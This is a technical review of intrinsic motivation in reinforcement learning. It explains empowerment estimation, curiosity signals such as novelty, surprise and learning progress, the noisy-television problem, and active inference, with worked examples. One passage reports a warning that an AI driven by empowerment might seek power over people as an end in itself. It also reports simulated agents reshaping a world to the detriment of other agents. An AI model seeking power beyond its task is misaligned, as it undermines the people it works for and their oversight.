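Cells with high empowerment in the maze also tended to have a short average distance to all the others, so a local calculation gave some indication of how central a cell was in the whole maze. Salge and colleagues could not say how generally this holds, since a region just beyond the agent's horizon might be completely different. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) analyses the connection between empowerment and central states mathematically.

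Adding up the empowerment of single moves can miss control that takes several moves. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes an agent that makes two choices, each 0 or 1. A screen shows 0 until both choices are complete, then shows 1 if they differed and 0 if they matched. The first choice has no visible effect. If the agent made it at random and has forgotten it, the second choice does not help to predict the screen either. Each move then has zero empowerment on its own, but the two together determine what the screen finally shows and have an empowerment of 1 bit.

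### Calculating it

When results are uncertain, the agent has to find the best probabilities p(a). The standard method for small problems is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm:

1. Start with equal probabilities for all actions.
2. For each action, calculate d(a) = Σ p(s′ | a) log₂ [ p(s′ | a) / p(s′) ], which measures how much its results differ from the average over all actions.
3. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
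4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the average of d(a), which is the estimate of empowerment, stops changing.

Suppose a switch is down and the agent can push it up, push it down or leave it alone. The last two actions have the same effect, so if all three are equally likely, the switch will be down afterwards two times in three. Then d is log₂ 3 for pushing up and log₂ 1.5 for each of the other two actions, and the estimate is 0.92 bits. One update changes the probabilities to 1/2 for pushing up and 1/4 for each of the others. The two positions are then equally likely, and the estimate is 1 bit, which is correct.

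The calculation grows quickly, because five actions allow 3,125 sequences of five moves and almost ten million sequences of ten. It also requires the probability of every result. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both problems by estimating a lower bound. They use the fact that mutual information is symmetric:

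I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

This form asks how well one can work out the action from its result. A neural network q, the decoder, learns to guess the action from the states before and after it. Since no guesses can beat the true probabilities on average,

I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[ log₂ q(a | s, S′) ]

For the switch that goes wrong 10 per cent of the time, a decoder that gives the matching action a probability of 0.9 reaches the true value of 0.53 bits. An underconfident decoder that gives it 0.7 yields 0.36 bits, and an overconfident one that gives it 0.99 yields 0.32. The agent doesn't need to know the probabilities of the results, because it can average log₂ q over its own experience. Belikov adds that an action is usually easier to predict than a future state, because there are fewer possible actions than future states.

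Mohamed and Rezende alternate between improving the decoder and adjusting the probabilities of the actions. A further network learns to predict the resulting estimate for any state. They compared these estimates with exact values in small grid worlds of up to 400 states, although their method received only images of the rooms. The estimated and exact maps of high and low empowerment matched, and in a world with two rooms the correlation rounded to 1.00.

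They then tried worlds too large for exact calculation, with a horizon of five moves. Empowerment was highest around a key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door the key opened. In a maze filling with lava, the agent walled off a corridor to protect itself. It had no reward for surviving, but each move towards safety preserved more of its options. These are demonstrations in small simulated worlds, and later attempts to use the method on harder tasks went badly, as the comparison below shows.

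### Plans and reactions

The calculations so far assume that the agent chooses a sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without reacting to what it observes, which can badly underestimate its control. Suppose a signal turns green or red at random just before the agent sets a switch. After green, pushing the switch up turns a lamp on and pushing it down turns the lamp off. After red, the effects are reversed. If only the lamp counts, an agent that must choose in advance has 0 bits of empowerment, because the lamp is equally likely to end up on or off whatever it chooses. An agent that can look at the signal first has 1 bit.

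*Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) gives a case where the difference between fixed plans and reactive policies is large, although Salge and colleagues expected it to be small in most cases. In the paper's grid world, a wrong move can send the agent back to the start, and this becomes more likely as a fixed plan gets longer. An agent that uses fixed plans to estimate empowerment therefore gets a low estimate for the open centre and heads for a narrow corridor. If it uses policies that react to each state, its estimate for the centre keeps growing with the number of moves, and it stays there.

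Letting an agent react to what it observes creates a new problem, which Belikov illustrates with a robot that watches a dealer stack cards on a table. The robot waves left for a red card and right for a black one. Anyone can later work out its movements from the stack, so its actions and the final state share one bit of information per card, although the robot has no control over the cards. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) instead uses directed information, which counts only how much actions improve the prediction of later states when earlier states are already known. The robot's waving does not help predict the next card, so it adds nothing to this measure.

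Another distinction is between the control a state makes available and the control an agent has learned to use. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, call these potential and effective empowerment. If an agent has the four-position dial but has only learned to reach two of its positions, its potential empowerment is 2 bits and its effective empowerment is 1 bit. In their definition, the agent chooses among skills, which are reactive policies labelled by a variable z:

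potential E(s₀) = max over skill policies of I(Z; S₊ | s₀)

S₊ is a state at a random later time, with earlier times more likely. Without the maximum, the formula gives the effective empowerment of one particular set of skills.

### Learning skills to estimate control

Researchers already had methods for training agents to acquire many distinguishable skills. Such methods make effective empowerment large, usually from one starting point, but do not teach the agent to move to places where it would have more control. Ji and colleagues add a second policy for that purpose. Their algorithm, Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), repeats these steps:

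1. The "potential policy" acts for 100 steps and reaches some state s₀.
2. The algorithm draws a skill z at random, and the "skill policy" carries it out from s₀ until the episode ends.
3. A classifier learns to identify z from s₀ and a later state.
4. The skill policy learns to make its skills easy to identify. Its reward for reaching state s′ is log [ q(z | s₀, s′) / p(z) ], where q is the classifier's probability for the correct skill and p is the probability of drawing it.
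5. The algorithm averages the return the skill policy expects from a state over eight random skills. This average estimates the state's empowerment and serves as the reward for the potential policy.

Suppose an agent has four equally likely skills. If each leads to a different corner of a room, the classifier can identify every skill with certainty, and the average reward is log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits. The average is lower near a wall, where two of the skills might end in the same place, so the potential policy learns to move away from the wall.

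With accurate expected returns, the estimate can never exceed the true empowerment. An imperfect classifier can only lower it, and the learned skills may not be the best possible ones:

estimate ≤ effective empowerment ≤ potential empowerment

Ji and colleagues prove that alternating between refitting the classifier and improving the skills never reduces effective empowerment from a given starting state. The proof assumes a perfect classifier and exact improvements, which neural networks do not provide.

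The two policies have to take turns within an episode. When Ji and colleagues instead trained both from the same starting state, the skills looked sensible there. But the potential policy no longer reliably found the centre of an arena or a pile of blocks, because the agent had not practised its skills in the places where it needed to estimate their value.

### What the larger agents did

They tested SEE in three environments. The first has a simulated ant in an arena with a ball, the second has a robot gripper with three cubes, and the third is Craftax-Classic, a fast version of the survival game Crafter. In Crafter, a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters.

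| Test | What counts towards empowerment | What the potential policy does | What the skills then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | All 42 features of the ant and ball | Goes to the centre of the arena | Walk outwards in different directions |
| AntSoccer | The ball's position | Goes to the ball | Kick it in different directions |
| BuilderBench | The cubes' positions | Moves behind the cubes | Knock them in different directions |
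| Craftax-Classic | Twelve features of the inventory | Gathers materials and makes tools | Mine, build and make more tools |

In the three tests with continuous movement, Ji and colleagues compared SEE with Mohamed and Rezende's method and with LatentGCE, a 2021 method that learns a simplified model of the results of actions. The two comparison methods evaluate states using fixed sequences of actions. Neither moved the ant to the centre of the arena or kept it reliably near the ball. With LatentGCE, the ant sometimes kicked the ball into a corner, where it could do less with it.

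SEE was clearly better, but the comparison is limited because neither earlier method had complete public code, so Ji and colleagues had to write their own versions. Mohamed and Rezende's method also failed to find the upright position of a simple pendulum, where empowerment is highest, so scale alone does not explain its poor performance.

In Craftax-Classic, SEE unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements per episode after a billion steps, with no reward for any of them. The best earlier result the paper cites for an agent with only intrinsic rewards was about 5.5 achievements after the same number of steps. The billion steps don't include the ones SEE used to train the classifier, when it copied states and tried new skills from them. These added about 0.9 simulated steps for every counted one. An agent outside a simulator could not copy states.

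A variant of SEE raises doubts about how much of the score comes from seeking empowerment. The reward in step 4 includes a correction that makes the average a lower bound on mutual information but discourages exploration. SEE starts without the correction and adds it gradually. When Ji and colleagues left it out throughout training, the agent unlocked more than nine achievements, although its estimates no longer measured empowerment. When they applied it from the start, the agent unlocked far fewer. Rewarding the agent for producing distinguishable results therefore seems to account for much of its progress in the game, whether or not it measures its control correctly.

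Early in training, some agents surrounded themselves with plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared, which Ji and colleagues describe as building a house. Agents also dodged and killed zombies. An agent trained only to survive learned to protect itself but not to make the more complex items, so learning to survive does not by itself explain the crafting.

The evidence for house-building consists of selected episodes from all five training runs, with no count of how often it happened. The agents may also have built because placing objects changed their inventory, and only inventory changes counted towards empowerment. Placing a table uses up wood, and placing a plant uses up a sapling.

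Ji and colleagues restricted empowerment to the inventory because an agent with control over its health, hunger and thirst could lower its health as well as raise it. A skill for getting hurt would then count as much as a skill for healing. The potential and skill policies still received the agent's full observations, which cover only part of the game world, but the classifier evaluated skills only by their effect on the inventory.

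### Control of what?

The restriction shows that somebody has to decide which variables matter. In the box experiment, an agent that could push the box but not perceive it had the same empowerment everywhere, as if there were no box. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes this decision in its definition of empowerment, as a "sensor" that selects the parts of the state the agent seeks to control. Ant and AntSoccer use the same arena but different selected variables, so the agent goes to the centre in Ant and to the ball in AntSoccer.

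Mohamed and Rezende argue that an agent that learns from images does not need a hand-picked list of variables, since it can consider every object it sees. But then every visible change counts, even a trivial one. Counting more variables can also make the measure useless. If an agent's sensors recorded all its past actions, every sequence of actions would lead to a different result, and every state would have the same empowerment. Every state also has the same empowerment if the agent looks 100 moves ahead in a small maze where it can reach every cell from anywhere. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-knowing and all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one state to another.

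With continuous variables, empowerment also depends on how finely the agent can distinguish results. If the result is the agent's action plus random noise, and the action has a variance of at most 1, the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + 1/N), where N is the variance of the noise. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, this is 3.3 bits; at 0.01 it is 6.6 bits, and without noise it is infinite. An agent could then get a very high score by moving one joint by tiny, distinguishable amounts. To prevent this, Ji and colleagues add noise to the states given to the classifier in the continuous tests. Even so, when they gave the ant a more flexible classifier, its estimated empowerment rose while its behaviour got worse.

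### A reason to stay with a toy

Even with sensible variables, empowerment does not distinguish good results from bad ones, so the button and its reverse score the same. Klyubin and colleagues note that an animal living in darkness would keep its eyes if it could produce a flash it could see, whether or not the flash was useful. Salge and colleagues accept that an agent that seeks only empowerment will not go to a goal in a state with little empowerment, such as a dead end.

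An agent that increases its own control may also reduce the control others have. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), simulated agents could rearrange a world made of blocks. Flying agents cleared the blocks from the middle, while climbing agents built a world that suited climbing. A world rebuilt for one kind of agent usually gave the other kinds less empowerment. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, warn that an AI motivated by empowerment might seek power over people as an end in itself, in addition to any power it needed for a task.

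Seeking empowerment can also keep an agent in one place. Belikov imagines an agent that becomes obsessed with a switch with many settings. A dial with 1,024 positions gives 10 bits of empowerment in one move, while the best cell in the maze gives 5.5 bits in five moves. The agent could turn the dial forever without learning anything new.

Belikov doubts that any change to the agent's own reward can solve this, and suggests changing its surroundings instead. If actions used up energy and a tired agent's movements became unreliable, turning the dial would give less and less control, and the agent would have to leave to find food. Other agents might compete for the dial or disturb it. But they might also divide the dials among themselves, or exchange meaningless messages with predictable replies, because both would also give each agent control. Belikov proposes experiments to test these ideas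 but has not run them.

### Control that the agent does not know it has

An agent needs to know something about what its actions do before it can calculate its empowerment. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) makes this explicit by holding fixed the probability of each result given an action and varying only the probabilities of the actions. Salge and colleagues likewise say that empowerment helps an agent choose among states once it knows what its actions do nearby, and that it is not designed to make the agent explore.

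Suppose an agent has never touched a switch and thinks it is equally likely to be wired in either of two ways. Under one wiring, pushing the switch up turns a lamp on and pushing it down turns the lamp off. The other wiring reverses this. The agent predicts that the lamp is equally likely to be on or off after either action, so it calculates an empowerment of 0 bits. One push would reveal the wiring and raise its empowerment to 1 bit. An agent that looks only one move ahead has no reason to try the switch. An agent that plans two moves ahead and treats its beliefs as part of the state would see that it can test the switch first and then turn the lamp on or off as it chooses.

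Methods that learn from experience, such as SEE, do not need a complete model in advance, but their estimates of empowerment depend on the skills the agent has already learned. A workshop full of unfamiliar tools may offer great potential empowerment, but an agent that can't yet use any of them will give it a low value and may leave before learning how. SEE reduces this risk by drawing skills at random and encouraging exploration early in training. Curiosity, which rewards an agent for learning, addresses the problem more directly.

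### Empowerment alongside a reward

An agent with a task can seek both reward and control. The simplest way is to add a small bonus for empowerment to the reward, so that the agent maximises the sum of r + βE(s) over time. This objective distinguishes the button from its reverse, because only one of them brings more food.

The weight β is hard to choose. Suppose an agent can stay in a corridor with 1 bit of empowerment and 0.7 units of food per moment, or in a room with the 10-bit dial and no food. With β = 0.1, the corridor is worth 0.8 and the room is worth 1.0, so the agent chooses the room and gets no food. With β = 0.01, the corridor is worth 0.71 and the room is worth 0.10.

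Hayashi and Takahashi suggest lowering the weight on empowerment over time so that the task's reward eventually dominates. They study Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns to predict its own actions instead of planning over every possible future as AIXI does, and argue that its learning amounts to maximising empowerment. This argument is weaker than their paper's title suggests. They show that a gap between the agent's policy and the best policy shrinks to zero, which in their formula makes a lower bound on mutual information exact but does not increase the mutual information itself. The paper reports no experiments.

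Mohamed and Rezende mention a safer combination, which rewards changes in empowerment. With a discount factor γ, the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

γE(s′) − E(s)

Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to γᵀE(s_T) − E(s₀), because the intermediate terms cancel. If empowerment is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term goes to zero as T grows, and the second depends only on the starting state. Every policy therefore gets the same total bonus, so the best policy for the task remains the best. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved this in 1999 for all bonuses of this form.

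The bonus can still speed up learning, because an agent that picks up a key gets a signal at once instead of waiting for the reward behind the door. It also removes the reason to stay with the dial, since with γ = 0.99 each further moment there brings a bonus of 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1. Mohamed and Rezende did not test this version. In their experiments, the agent moved to whichever neighbouring state had the highest expected empowerment.

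## What does curiosity reward, and does it teach an agent about its own effects?

A curious agent would lose interest in a dial with 1,024 positions once it knew what each one did, unlike an agent that seeks only empowerment. But researchers have defined curiosity in several ways, and under some definitions the agent gets stuck watching a television.

### Four signals

Novelty rewards an agent for doing what it has seldom done. If N(s,a) counts how often it has taken action a in state s, including this time, a common choice is

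novelty = 1/√N(s,a)

Counting breaks down when states are camera images, because exactly the same image almost never recurs. Random network distillation, from *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), estimates familiarity without counting:

1. Create a neural network with random weights that turns each state into a list of numbers, and never change it.
2. Train a second network to predict those numbers for the states the agent visits.
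3. Reward the agent with the second network's squared error, which is small for states it has often seen.

This method was the first to beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

Prediction error rewards an agent for being surprised:

surprise = −log₂ p(s′ | s, a)

Here p is the agent's own prediction. For images, programmers usually replace the logarithm with the squared distance between the predicted and actual result. The intrinsic curiosity module, explained below, is the best-known algorithm of this kind.

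Information gain rewards an agent for changing its mind. If θ stands for the unknown facts about how the world responds, the reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's beliefs after and before a result:

information gain = KL( p(θ | result) ‖ p(θ) )

VIME, an algorithm that Rein Houthooft and colleagues published in 2016, keeps a probability distribution over the weights of a network that predicts the next state. After each transition, it updates the distribution and gives the agent the divergence between the new and old distributions as a reward. Hou, An and Du (2025) object in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* that such methods need a lot of computation and are hard to apply to images.

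Their alternative is to reward learning progress, the fall in the agent's prediction error:

learning progress = old error − new error

Their algorithm works as follows:

1. A model predicts each new observation, and the algorithm records the logarithm of its squared error.
2. A second network learns from these records how large an error the previous version of the model would typically have made.
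3. The agent's reward is this expected old error minus the current model's actual error.
4. At regular intervals, the algorithm retrains both networks on the latest data.

Hou and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and is zero only when the agent has learned nothing. This is only a lower bound on the reward, so a large reward does not guarantee a large information gain.

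### The noisy television

Suppose an agent has never pressed a button and considers every reward rate equally likely. It predicts a reward with probability 0.5, so it expects 1 bit of surprise from the first press. If it knew the true rate p, its expected surprise would be the entropy of a reward with probability p, which averages 0.72 bits over all possible rates. The remaining 0.28 bits are the information it expects to gain about the button from that press, and the 0.72 bits are noise that learning cannot remove.

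The four signals come apart as the agent learns. Here they are for one more try of four different things:

| Next try | Novelty | Surprise (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Learning progress (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New button, first press | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Same button after 70 rewards in 100 presses | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.007 | below 0.001 |
| Coin known to be fair, after 100 tosses | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
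| Screen of 400 random black or white dots | 1.00 | 400 | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives the expected fall in surprise from this try to the next. The agent already knows that the dots are random.

An agent that maximises surprise will watch a screen of random noise indefinitely, which researchers call the noisy-television problem. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) explains that even an agent with a perfect model still receives a reward equal to the entropy of each transition, so it seeks out whatever is most random. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the problem appeared soon after Jürgen Schmidhuber first used prediction errors as rewards in 1991, and the first proposed solution was to reward errors that shrink over time.

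Whether an agent rewarded for novelty gets stuck watching a noisy television depends on how many different pictures the television can show. The same 2021 paper reports that agents rewarded by visit counts reliably avoid noisy televisions in small grid worlds, while *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) says that counting agents get stuck too. Both can be right, because a television with 1,024 pictures runs out of new ones. After 100,000 random changes of channel, the agent has seen each picture about 98 times on average. The 400 dots can form 2⁴⁰⁰ patterns, so every pattern the agent sees is new.

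Information gain is zero for the screen only because the agent knows that the dots are random. If it had to learn how often each of the 1,024 pictures appears, it would be learning real but useless facts. Starting from a uniform prior, it would still expect to gain about 0.07 bits from the next picture after 10,000 changes, as much as from the button after eight presses. The expected gain would eventually become too small to keep the agent watching, but that might take a very long time.

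### Curiosity about the button

None of the four signals depends on ΔP, the difference that pressing makes. An agent that keeps separate counts for pressing and waiting expects to gain 0.28 bits of information the first time it tries each one, whether or not the button is connected to anything.

Even so, information gain leads the agent to collect the right evidence. After 100 presses, another press is expected to yield 0.007 bits and a first wait 0.28 bits, so the agent stops pressing and waits. It keeps trying both actions until it knows both rates well, and can then calculate ΔP by subtraction.

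A surprise-seeking agent does worse. Once it knows that pressing brings a reward 70 per cent of the time and waiting 50 per cent, pressing gives 0.88 bits of surprise on average and waiting gives 1. It prefers to wait because the result is less predictable.

### Features that predict the agent's own action

Pathak and colleagues divide the things that can change an image into three kinds: things the agent controls; things it cannot control but that can affect it, such as a car someone else is driving; and things it cannot control and that do not affect it, such as leaves moving in the wind. They tried to design a curiosity reward based on surprise about only the first two kinds.

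Their intrinsic curiosity module uses three networks:

1. An encoder turns the images before and after an action into short lists of features, φ(s) and φ(s′).
2. An inverse model guesses the action from the two lists. The encoder and the inverse model train together, so the encoder keeps whatever helps with the guess.
3. A forward model predicts φ(s′) from φ(s) and the action. The agent's reward is proportional to the squared error, ‖predicted φ(s′) − φ(s′)‖².

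Leaves don't help the inverse model work out whether the agent turned left or right, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent them, and the agent gets no reward for failing to predict them. Pathak and colleagues tested this in the three-dimensional game Doom, where the agent had to find a vest about 270 steps away. When they replaced 40 per cent of its view with white noise, the agent still got a perfect score, while a version that predicted raw pixels did much worse than it had without the noise.

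The inverse model, like the decoder that Mohamed and Rezende used to estimate empowerment, recovers an action from its result. But an agent that seeks empowerment gets its reward when the decoder guesses the action correctly, whereas a curious agent gets it when the forward model predicts the result wrongly. The curious agent therefore looks for effects it cannot yet predict and moves on once it can. With no reward from the game, a curious agent crossed more than 30 per cent of the first level of Super Mario Bros., learning to kill and dodge enemies on the way. It did not get past a pit that takes 15 to 20 exact key presses to cross.

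The features cover less than Pathak and colleagues intended. Training the encoder to predict the agent's action encourages it to keep information about what the agent controls, but not about another driver's car that may be about to hit it. Burda and colleagues similarly warn in their large-scale study that the features may omit important things the agent cannot immediately affect. The features can also miss delayed effects. If a lever opens a gate a minute later, seeing the gate open doesn't help predict what the agent is doing at that moment.

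The method works poorly when the agent controls a source of noise. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze of nine rooms and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

The module's design helps to explain why. A new picture reveals that the agent pressed the remote control, so detecting the change helps the inverse model identify that action. The encoder processes each image separately, so the inverse model can detect a change only if the features distinguish one picture from another. Those features also carry the random content of the pictures, which the forward model can never predict. The white noise in the Doom test changed at every step whatever the agent did, so it gave the inverse model no information about the agent's action.

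Hou and colleagues confirmed the weakness in a simulated car by adding a control that froze the car and replaced its observations with random numbers. The share of positions and speeds the agent explored then fell from 91 to 13 per cent with action-predictive features, and from 77 to 67 per cent with learning progress. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) keeps prediction error but adds representations learned in hindsight, to separate noise from novelty.

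### Curiosity in people

Psychologists have proposed similar quantities. George Loewenstein's information-gap theory holds that people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. The learning-progress hypothesis, which came from robotics, ties curiosity to how fast a person's predictions are improving. The two differ when someone badly wants to answer a question but makes no progress on it, because the information gap remains while learning progress is zero.

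People often report the most curiosity when they are moderately confident of an answer. If curiosity follows expected learning progress, this pattern should appear only for some kinds of learning. Expected progress on the button is highest at the first press, at 0.08 bits, and then falls to 0.04, so curiosity about the button should only decline. For a skill that people learn slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, curiosity should peak in the middle.

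Feeling curious is also different from seeking an answer. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (Liquin, 2026) reports three experiments with 419 people in total. In the first, volunteers had to press a key 15 or 60 times to see the answer to a trivia question. Their average curiosity, on a scale of one to seven, was 3.53 for answers that took 15 presses and 3.56 for those that took 60. In the later experiments, people could decline the work, and effort did affect whether they sought the answer. A model of how people explore therefore needs a penalty for effort as well as a measure of curiosity.

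A dispute in 2024 concerned the sign of learning progress. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Koolen and colleagues, 2024) defines learning progress as the decrease in prediction error. In the study, 70 volunteers guessed where cartoon animals would reappear and could switch to another animal at any time. If a volunteer's average error with one animal falls from 0.5 to 0.3, progress is +0.2 and the volunteer should stay. If the animal then changes its habits and the error rises to 0.6, progress is −0.3 and the volunteer should leave, even though there is now something new to learn.

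Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, criticise a review by Poli and colleagues that used this definition. They propose |old error − new error|, so that a rise in error attracts the learner as much as a fall. They cite an experiment in which people's exploratory responses rose from 5 to 40 per cent within three or four trials of a change in the task, then slowly declined. This is evidence against the signed version, but an agent that sought prediction errors would behave the same way. They also cite more direct evidence from a study of mental arithmetic, in which the absolute version explained people's behaviour and pupil size better than the signed one.

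Taking the absolute value of the change in error also lets noise affect the reward again. A learner that always predicts 3.5 for the roll of a die makes a squared error of 0.25, 2.25 or 6.25. The signed change in this error from one roll to the next averages zero, but the absolute change averages 2.7, however long the learner continues. Averaging errors over blocks of 100 rolls before comparing them reduces this to about 0.3, but the learner then takes longer to detect a real change. Chartouny and colleagues conclude that no single formula is standard and that experiments should compare several.

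### Adding information to preferences

An agent with a task has to weigh curiosity against reward. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats both perception and action as Bayesian inference, puts the two into one quantity called expected free energy. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, write it in a form equivalent to

G(a) = −E[ ln p*(o) ] − E[ KL( q(s | o, a) ‖ q(s | a) ) ]

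The agent chooses the action with the lowest G. In the formula, o is what the agent will observe, s is the hidden state of the world, and q is the agent's beliefs. The probability distribution p* represents its goals by giving high probability to the observations it prefers. The first term is small when the agent expects to see what it prefers. The second subtracts the information it expects to gain about the hidden state. Both terms use natural logarithms, so they are measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

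Suppose an agent has one move left. It can press a button that always delivers food, or turn over the top card of a shuffled pack and get no food. Its preference is 0.9 for food and 0.1 for no food, and it does not care whether it sees a card or which one. Pressing the button has a G of −ln 0.9 = 0.11. Turning over the card has a G of −ln 0.1 − ln 52 = 2.30 − 3.95 = −1.65, which is lower, so the agent turns over the card. It would press the button only if its preference for food were more than 52 times its preference for no food.

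A Bayes-optimal planner takes the food, because it values information only for later rewards and has no later move. The card also brings back the noisy-television problem. How a coin has landed is a hidden state until the agent looks, so in this formula every toss of a coin known to be fair gives 0.69 nats of information. Some versions of active inference add a term for information about the world's fixed parameters. That term would be zero for the coin, but the term for hidden states remains. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) reports simulations of an agent that had to discover a rule. When the agent sought information only about hidden states, it could not decide between two hypotheses after 32 trials. Information about parameters and about whole models helped it to separate them.

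*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) gives a reason why adding an information term can still be sensible. Standard active inference plans a whole sequence of actions as though the agent would learn nothing along the way, so it overlooks the benefit of changing course. The information term partly makes up for this. Wei proves that it lowers an upper bound on how much reward the agent loses compared with a Bayes-optimal agent.

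This is modest support, since a lower limit on the loss need not mean a lower loss. The proof also assumes that preferences are strong enough to keep the agent from being distracted, and that every step brings at least 2 nats of information, enough to pick out one of seven equally likely possibilities. A more recent version of active inference plans for its own future learning, so its later rewards already include the value of information and the extra term counts it again. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) finds that if preferences are infinitely strong, this version maximises reward over any finite number of steps, whereas the standard one does so only one step ahead.

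### What is a nat worth?

Supporters of active inference say the information term follows from a more general principle. In their theory, the brain minimises variational free energy, a measure of how badly its beliefs fit its observations, and expected free energy extends this measure to the future. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley dispute this derivation in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020). They argue that because variational free energy penalises large changes of belief, its natural extension to the future would discourage an agent from seeking information, whereas expected free energy rewards such changes.

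*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) argues that expected free energy follows from ordinary free energy if the agent's model includes additional "epistemic priors". *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) explains that these priors depend on the agent's current beliefs and favour informative actions and states. Adding them makes the derivation work by moving the preference for information from the objective into the model, but doesn't explain why an agent should have that preference.

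The main practical objection is that nobody has said how much reward a nat is worth. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, prove that no fixed rate works in general, because information gain shrinks faster than the agent's uncertainty about rewards. The button illustrates this:

| | 6 rewards in 8 presses | 70 rewards in 100 presses |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the estimated reward rate | 0.138 | 0.045 |
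| Expected information gain from one more press, in nats | 0.047 | 0.0049 |
| Square root of the information gain | 0.217 | 0.070 |

The standard deviation falls to about a third, but the information gain falls to about a tenth. If the best action happens to give poor rewards early on, the bonus soon becomes too small to make up for the low estimate, and the agent may never try that action again. Its total loss then grows in proportion to time. Kandemir and Çelikok instead use the square root of the information gain, which stays at about one and a half times the standard deviation in the table. With suitable scaling, the loss grows only with the square root of time when the agent can tell apart all the states that matter.

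Other researchers defend the sum by adjusting the weight it gives to information. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, prove that an agent with enough weight on information learns the truth and keeps its total loss bounded, while too much weight makes it explore needlessly. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) re-estimates the weight as the agent learns, raising it when useful information is scarce and lowering it as beliefs approach the accuracy the agent needs. These results apply to an agent with a well-chosen weight, which supports Kandemir and Çelikok's point that the formula alone does not supply one.

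Kandemir and Çelikok find that information gain, even with the square root, gives no better guarantee than a standard bonus based on uncertainty about rewards, as long as the agent's objective stays the same. Information gain does better when the agent or someone else keeps choosing new objectives based on what the agent has seen. The standard bonus covers only errors that matter to an objective fixed beforehand, and a new objective can depend on facts the agent has neglected.

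## Which drive best explains how people and machines explore?

An agent that expects to face new objectives can prepare by learning how the world works or by gaining control over it. In *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that these are nearly the same, and that this helps explain how children learn what causes what. Other researchers have compared curiosity and empowerment directly in children, adults and simulated agents, and reached different answers.

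### Is learning causes the same as gaining control?

Gopnik's argument has four steps:

1. X causes Y if an intervention that changed X would also change Y. Philosophers call this the interventionist account of causation.
2. Deliberate actions usually count as interventions.
3. Empowerment is high where varying an action reliably varies the outcome, which is also what an experimenter looks for when testing for a cause.
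4. So an agent that learns an accurate causal model necessarily gains empowerment, and an agent that gains empowerment ends up with a more accurate causal model, if only an implicit one.

The second step has exceptions. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* that an ideal intervention has no causes within the system it changes and affects the outcome only through the variable it sets. In the casino with the blinking lights, the gamblers' choices did not meet the first condition, because drink influenced both their choices and their odds.

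The argument is appealing partly because it would spare children an impossible search. Ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ causal diagrams, far too many to compare by Bayes' rule. A child who looks for things that respond to actions could find single causal links and build larger models from them. Gopnik cites experiments in which two-year-olds saw a hand push a toy car into a block, which turned on a light. The children then pushed the car into the block themselves. When the car had moved on its own, they looked towards the light but did not push the car. Until about age four, children seem to learn how to make things happen from actions, but not from other events that occur together.

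The word "necessarily" in the fourth step is too strong. The moon causes the tides, but nobody can move the moon. Someone who learns this has a better causal model but still can't control the tides. Gopnik answers that the intervention can be theoretical, since the tides would change if someone could move the moon. This supports the definition of a cause, but not the link to empowerment, which counts only actions the agent can take. The knowledge may help a sailor decide when to leave harbour, but a tide table that doesn't mention the moon would help just as much. A child who discovers that a toy's lever is disconnected has also improved a causal model without gaining any control.

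Another difficulty is that channel capacity depends on what actions really do, regardless of what the agent knows. A working switch gives 1 bit of empowerment both before and after the agent learns which way it is wired. Learning can raise only the agent's estimate of its empowerment or its effective empowerment, meaning the control it has learned to use. Yiu and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning usually treats empowerment as a feature of the environment and leaves out the agent's model, and they call for a formal theory connecting the two.

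An agent can also gain empowerment without learning anything, for example by walking to a junction in a familiar maze. A driver may know exactly how the accelerator affects a car's speed and noise, but not whether the speed causes the noise. Gopnik herself points out that people can gain control by changing the world as well as by understanding it, as engineers did when they invented the accelerator.

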